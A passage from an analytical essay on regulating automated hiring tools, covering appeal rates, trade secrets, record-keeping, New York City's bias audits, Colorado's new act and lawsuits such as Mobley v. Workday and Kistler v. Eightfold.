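The same problem would arise with the screening tool that rejected 760 of 1,000 applicants, 40 of them wrongly. Suppose half of those 40 read the notice, a quarter of the readers recognise the mistake, two of those five appeal, and the reviewer reverses one decision. If six unqualified applicants also appeal and fail, the employer can truthfully report that it received eight appeals and upheld seven of its decisions. It would have reversed about 0.13% of its rejections, although 5.3% were wrong, 40 times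 as many.

Applicants have good reasons not to appeal. An hour may be better spent on another application than on disputing a rejection. Some will fear that a complaint will count against them the next time they apply, and others will assume the employer was right. Reviewing a random sample of rejections avoids this problem because it does not depend on applicants appealing.

### Trade secrets

Firms object that explanations reveal how their software works. Crenshaw argued that Colorado should let people see the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself, because someone could use disclosed scores to reconstruct the model. That is possible with a simple model. A points formula with ten weights and a fixed starting value has 11 unknowns, so 11 applicants who pooled their data and scores could usually work it out exactly. But a formula that simple has little value as an invention,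 and copying a complex model would take far more scores.

Explaining a decision to one applicant reveals much less. The Denver employer can tell her that it recorded four months of experience and requires 12, and disclose nothing else about its software. Colorado's act also lets firms withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they have done so.

The weakness of that protection is that the firm decides for itself what is secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU court required a firm that relies on trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that national law can't make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is involved. This is better for the applicant, who can't judge a claim of secrecy about information she has never seen, but it takes time that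 few job seekers can spare.

### Gaming

Another objection is that people who learn what the software rewards will change their applications to suit it. Whether this does harm depends on what the software measures. Some applicants who learn that a job requires a forklift licence will get one, which helps both them and the employer. If they learn that the word "leadership" adds five points, they will add the word and the score will become less useful, though a score that rises because of one word was already not a very good measure of leadership.

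False claims are a more serious problem, but an employer can deal with many of them by asking for evidence. The Denver applicant would have to prove her 16 months with payslips or a reference. Colorado's act also exempts disclosures that would compromise fraud-prevention programmes required by law, which lets lenders keep some of their fraud checks private.

### Volume and cost

AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, objected that firms might have two months or less to comply once the rules were settled. In that time they would need to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and set up the required records. Crenshaw asked for at least a year and objected to the October draft's 15-day limit for listing every third party that held relevant data, arguing that firms can't trace all their suppliers' sources so quickly. SIFMA asked that firms be able to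 handle requests centrally instead of product by product, and that the rules exclude loan servicing and collection. The attorney general did not accept that exclusion, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

The complaint about the start date is reasonable, since the attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before the law takes effect. The pause in enforcement reduces firms' immediate risk, but it could end soon after a ruling.

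The staff time needed to handle appeals depends mostly on how many people appeal. If rejected applicants appealed as rarely as marketplace patients, an employer that rejected 760 people would have at most about eight reviews to do, which would take four hours at half an hour each. At the Medicare Advantage rate, it would have about 89 reviews, which would take 44 hours. Even that is less than the 63 hours needed to spend five minutes reading each rejected applicant's file.

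Those rates may not last. An applicant can now have a chatbot write an appeal in seconds and could send one after every rejection, while the Colorado reviewer has to work without AI. Employers could then receive hundreds of appeals for one vacancy and argue that reviewing them all is commercially unreasonable.

Sorting appeals by the alleged mistake would make a large number of them easier to handle. If 30 people complain that the software misread their dates of employment, the employer can fix the fault once and run every application again. This would also help applicants with the same problem who never appealed.

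## Records, audits and legal responsibility

An employer that finds a fault in its software can rerun every application only if it kept the applications and knows which version of the software scored them. A regulator, an auditor or a rejected applicant's lawyer needs the same records, plus evidence of what any human reviewer did.

### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

The Denver applicant had 16 months of experience, but the software recorded four. The table shows what each kind of record would add in her case.

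| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | Whether that version misread other people's dates, and that the cut-off was 60 |
| Inputs | That her CV listed 16 months and the software recorded four |
| Output | Her score of 52 |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the screen showed her CV or only the score |
| Time spent | Whether the reviewer could have read the CV |
| Reasons | Why the reviewer agreed with the software |
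| Final outcome and date | Whether the rejection came before or after the review |

Software usually logs its own scores, but the employer may have to set up a separate log of what the recruiter had on screen and for how long. The time a file was open is only an upper limit on the time spent reviewing it, because the recruiter can leave it open while away.

The employer should store the output rather than rely on reproducing it later. The developer may have replaced that version of the model, and a language model can score the same CV differently on a second run.

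Records of individual decisions don't reveal discrimination unless someone can compare groups, and many employers don't store applicants' ages or ethnicities with their scores. If an employer collects this information, the recruiter shouldn't see it, and European privacy law limits how long the employer may keep it.

### How long firms must keep records

| Rule | What firms must keep | Minimum period |
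|---|---|---|
| California's civil-rights regulations | Applications, personnel records, and data that an automated system used or produced | Four years |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | Three years |
| EU AI Act, for hiring from December 2027 | Logs that the system generates automatically | Six months |

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on employment discrimination, extended them to automated systems from 1 October 2025. Employers must keep records for four years, including data used to customise a system for a particular employer. A rejected applicant generally has three years to complain to the state's civil-rights agency, so the records should still exist when the complaint arrives.

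The Colorado General Assembly largely let each firm decide what its records should contain. Its act mentions version identifiers, changelogs and changes made to reduce risks, but not what the reviewer saw on screen or how long they spent reading it. To rebut Colorado's presumption of material influence, an employer will still need evidence of the review.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that they record events automatically. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies the minimum contents of these logs for certain biometric systems but not for hiring tools. Six months may be enough for an individual complaint in Germany, where a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination. But six months of logs are too few to study a pattern that develops over several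 years of hiring.

### What New York City's audits measure

Keeping records helps only if someone examines them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was an early test of mandatory audits. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must have an independent auditor check their hiring tools for bias each year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates that they use the tools.

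If a tool passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 40 White men, 20 White women, 20 Black men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 30% for each sex and each race, so only the combinations show that White women and Black men are selected at half the rate of White men and Black women.

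If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 75 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

The audit required by Local Law 144 does not cover age or disability. It also does not test whether the tool picks good employees, how many qualified people it rejects, or what recruiters do with its scores. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.5 has complied, but anyone who sues it for discrimination can use that ratio as evidence.

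### Why so few employers published one

Wright, Muenster and colleagues found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers they checked. New York City's rules give employers wide discretion to conclude that they don't need an audit. A hiring tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 60% isn't covered. If the recruiter combines the two by judgement, nobody can observe the weights.

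These rules should still cover an employer that rejects 190 people by rank before any interviews, because rank alone decided those rejections. But the employer itself assesses whether the rules apply, and it has an obvious reason not to publish a poor result, since publishing nothing hurts it only if the city investigates. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the fines at up to $1,500 per violation per day, which would come to about $550,000 over a year.

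In practice, the city rarely investigated. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors had no power to confirm them, but a gap that large suggests the department's checks were superficial.

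DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the compliance reviews and the handling of complaints. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Applicants also had little reason to complain if they didn't know about the software. A summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) notes that the department had particular trouble finding violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

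The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Neither step changes the narrow definition. The city could make the law easier to enforce without changing it. It could require every employer that scores applicants to file either an audit or a short statement of why it doesn't need one, which would give inspectors a list to check.

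### Who is liable for a biased result

An employer can be liable for discrimination it didn't intend. Under the theory of disparate impact, applicants can challenge a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. Under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, the employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win if the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked.

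This test applies whether or not a person approved each result. Fair decisions later in the process don't necessarily protect the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of White candidates. The agency then promoted a larger share of Black candidates (23%) than White candidates (13.5%) and argued that the overall result was fair. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because the law protects individuals, and the exam had kept some of them from being considered. By the same reasoning, an employer can still be liable for a biased shortlist even if a recruiter picks a balanced group from it.

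Some states now address automated systems in their discrimination laws. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. Employers must give notice that they use AI for such decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect in October 2026, says that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills. Colorado's act contains a similar provision.

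California's 2025 regulations make it unlawful to use an automated system that discriminates against a protected group. They also treat evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a claim or defence. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. New York's law does not give employers this reason to test. However, an employer that finds a problem and ignores it may be worse off than one that never tested.

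### Mobley v. Workday

When an employer buys hiring software, the developer may also be liable. The leading case concerns Workday, whose recruitment platform collects and screens applications for other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform from 2017 onwards and says he was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

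In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He argued that employment law should apply to the software company as an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in July 2024 that Workday was not plausibly an employment agency but could plausibly be an agent of employers. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers had handed Workday a job they traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants, Workday could be liable for how it did that job. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact to continue.

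The order distinguishes an agent from the maker of a tool. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's developer would not be the employer's agent, because the program would only be applying the employer's rule. According to the complaint, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

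An agent normally acts under the control of whoever appointed it, but an employer can't inspect the rules inside Workday's software, which weakens the theory. Chang (2026) replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that the law requires only a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, override results or end the contract. This reading is reasonable, and California's 2025 regulations had already taken a similar approach. They define an agent as someone who acts for an employer "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer", including through an automated system. Chang also counts the plaintiffs' complaint as independent support for the theory, which is less persuasive because plaintiffs naturally adopt a theory that helps them.

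Legal responsibility is harder to determine when the software only makes recommendations. Chang argues that the developer is an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one input among several. On that view, a developer's liability depends partly on how carefully its customers' recruiters work. The developer can't supervise them, but it can record how often they override its scores and choose whether its screen shows the CV before the score.

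### From one applicant to a nationwide case

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 and over could join. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she found that the applicants shared a central question: whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older people. Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone, but Lin pointed to the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with a job advert and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that even if the software could not reject anyone by itself, taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection.

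That ruling applied a lenient standard, and its only direct effect was to allow applicants to be notified of the case. Workday told the court that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In July 2025 Lin added to the case two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

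HR Dive reports that Workday then challenged the age claim itself, arguing in January 2026 that federal age-discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, as two federal appeals courts have held. The California court had ruled the opposite in 2017. Workday argued that the 2017 decision had relied on a federal agency's view, and that the Supreme Court had since told courts to stop deferring to agencies. Lin disagreed that the decision depended on deference. Workday asked for permission to appeal at once, and *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that both sides had finished their written arguments on the request by late April. In June, Lin refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). If a higher court eventually sides with Workday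 on age, the race and disability claims could continue because they rest on other statutes.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, so that it reproduces existing biases, which Workday denies. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply of 10 November. Workday opposed the proposed classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability, and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It made these main arguments:

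- Workday made none of the decisions. Recruiters at each employer did, so a court would have to examine them job by job.
- Each employer chooses whether to switch the features on, and there is no evidence that the software scored the great majority of the 15,000.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.
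- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others had handed over did not include it.

The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. At that rate, over 92% of applications fail. Most applicants would therefore report rejection or silence with or without a biased tool, and only comparing rates could reveal a difference.

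Mobley's own record isn't proof of discrimination. On the same figures, someone with an average chance on every application would have only about a one in 2,700 chance of failing 100 times in a row. But people's chances vary widely, and those who get an early offer usually stop applying, so the people with 100 applications are disproportionately those who struggle to find work, for whatever reason.

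Workday's points about unscored applicants and missing ages are partly about records. If employers had logged which software version scored each applicant and what the recruiter did next, the parties could count how many of the 15,000 the software had assessed. Better records would also have supplied the missing ages, though an expert might estimate some of them from graduation dates.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, and few could afford to sue a large company over one lost job.

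### The claim against Eightfold

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court on 20 January 2026, concerns Eightfold's software, which recommends candidates to recruiters. The plaintiffs argue that the software's assessments are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law best known for regulating credit files. They also rely on a similar California law. These claims don't require proof of discrimination. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Jenny Yang, is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law.

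If the plaintiffs are right, applicants would gain strong rights against errors. Before an employer rejects someone because of a consumer report, it must give that person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The company that compiled the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible, and must investigate any errors the person disputes. The Denver applicant would have seen the four-month figure before the rejection became final and could have disputed it. People can sue over violations, and if a violation is wilful, a court can award each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss.

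The main question is whether the act regulates companies like Eightfold. A credit agency gathers information about people and sells reports on them. A developer whose software only analyses the CVs an employer already holds can argue that it is supplying a tool, much as Workday does. The argument is weaker if the developer adds information from elsewhere. Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this law because Eightfold recommends candidates for a recruiter to review and doesn't reject anyone, which would make it harder to call the company an agent.

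### Developers' duties in Colorado

Colorado's act deals with developers directly. From 1 January 2027, a developer that sells a system for consequential decisions must give each deployer:

- a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations, including when not to use it;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
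- the information the deployer needs for its notices to applicants.

The developer must also report updates that are likely to affect the system's results, but only "within a reasonable time". An employer could therefore score hundreds of people with a new version before learning of the update.

The act lets people hold the developer, the employer or both liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, each for its share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer used a typing test to predict honesty, for example, and the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to that use, the employer alone would be liable for any resulting discrimination.

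Dividing fault is fair to the defendants but can leave the person who wins without full payment. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and the developer 40%. Under the act, each company owes only its own share unless existing law already makes it responsible for the whole amount. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may receive only $60,000.

Colorado also voids indemnity clauses that make one company pay for the other's own discrimination. Such clauses are common in software contracts, and Chang regards them as the normal way for developers and employers to share risk. That works between two large companies with good lawyers, but a small employer usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. A developer that could pass every claim on to its customers would have less reason to test its product. Both companies may still buy insurance,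 and the ban doesn't protect an employer that uses a properly documented system for something its developer never intended.

### Colorado's single enforcer

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's duties on notices, records, correction and human review. If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the firm first gets a warning and 60 days to fix it. The attorney general can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated. The cure provision expires at the start of 2030.

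A cure period makes sense for a new law with complicated duties because it lets firms, especially small ones, correct honest mistakes without a court case. It does less for the people affected: an employer that sends 760 overdue notices within 60 days of a warning may avoid any penalty, but the job will have been filled months earlier. A firm that expects a warning before any penalty also has little reason to comply promptly, particularly when the state has budgeted so little for enforcement.

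The pause in xAI's lawsuit currently prevents all enforcement. The company sued in federal court in April 2026, arguing among other things that Colorado's 2024 act violated its freedom of speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The replacement act imposes no duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so some of the original arguments may no longer apply. Unless the judge rules soon, the law will take effect on 1 January with no immediate risk of a penalty for firms.

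### The federal retreat

Federal agencies used to support cases like Mobley's. The EEOC filed a brief on his side in April 2024. In January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, and in April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funding.

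None of this changed Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact expressly. Applicants can still sue employers under it, and states can enforce their own laws. But applicants have lost a public agency with the power to demand data from employers and the money to analyse it. This matters most when one person's rejection reveals very little.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from filling the gap. A budget bill included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and named Colorado's law as an example of a harmful one. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress does not appear to have passed one by December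 2026. A federal law aimed only at AI rules would probably override Colorado's notice and review requirements but leave in place ordinary discrimination law, which applies to both biased paper tests and software.

### Whether applicants should be able to sue

Applicants can already sue for discrimination. The dispute is over whether they should also be able to sue when a firm fails to send a notice, explain a decision or provide a review. Colorado's act and California's SB 947 both leave enforcement of these duties to public officials.

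The best argument for private lawsuits is that public enforcement has been weak wherever there is evidence about it. New York City's department found one violation among 32 companies. Federal agencies changed course within months of an election. Lawsuits also reveal facts that no public notice would. A court case forced the parties to exchange evidence, which is the only reason outsiders know that 112 of the employers in the *Mobley* declarations had enabled a disputed feature.

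The best argument against letting people sue for fixed sums is that damages can lose any connection with harm. Illinois lets people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation if their fingerprints are scanned without proper consent. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingers. Legislators changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once. A similar fixed sum for each violation in automated hiring could expose an employer to a ruinous claim over a badly worded notice sent to thousands of people, and many firms would settle even if they had a good defence.

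Lawsuits are also slow. The hearing on class actions against Workday will take place more than four years after Mobley sued, and it won't decide whether the software discriminated. A lawyer has little reason to take a single applicant's case, because it is hard to prove that the applicant would have got the job.

Legislators could limit the remedy instead of banning the lawsuits. The law might let an applicant ask a court to order the missing explanation or review and make the firm pay the legal costs, but allow damages only for a proven loss. This would remove most of the reason to sue over trivial mistakes. It would also give the Denver applicant a way to make the employer open her CV, though probably not in time for her to get that job.
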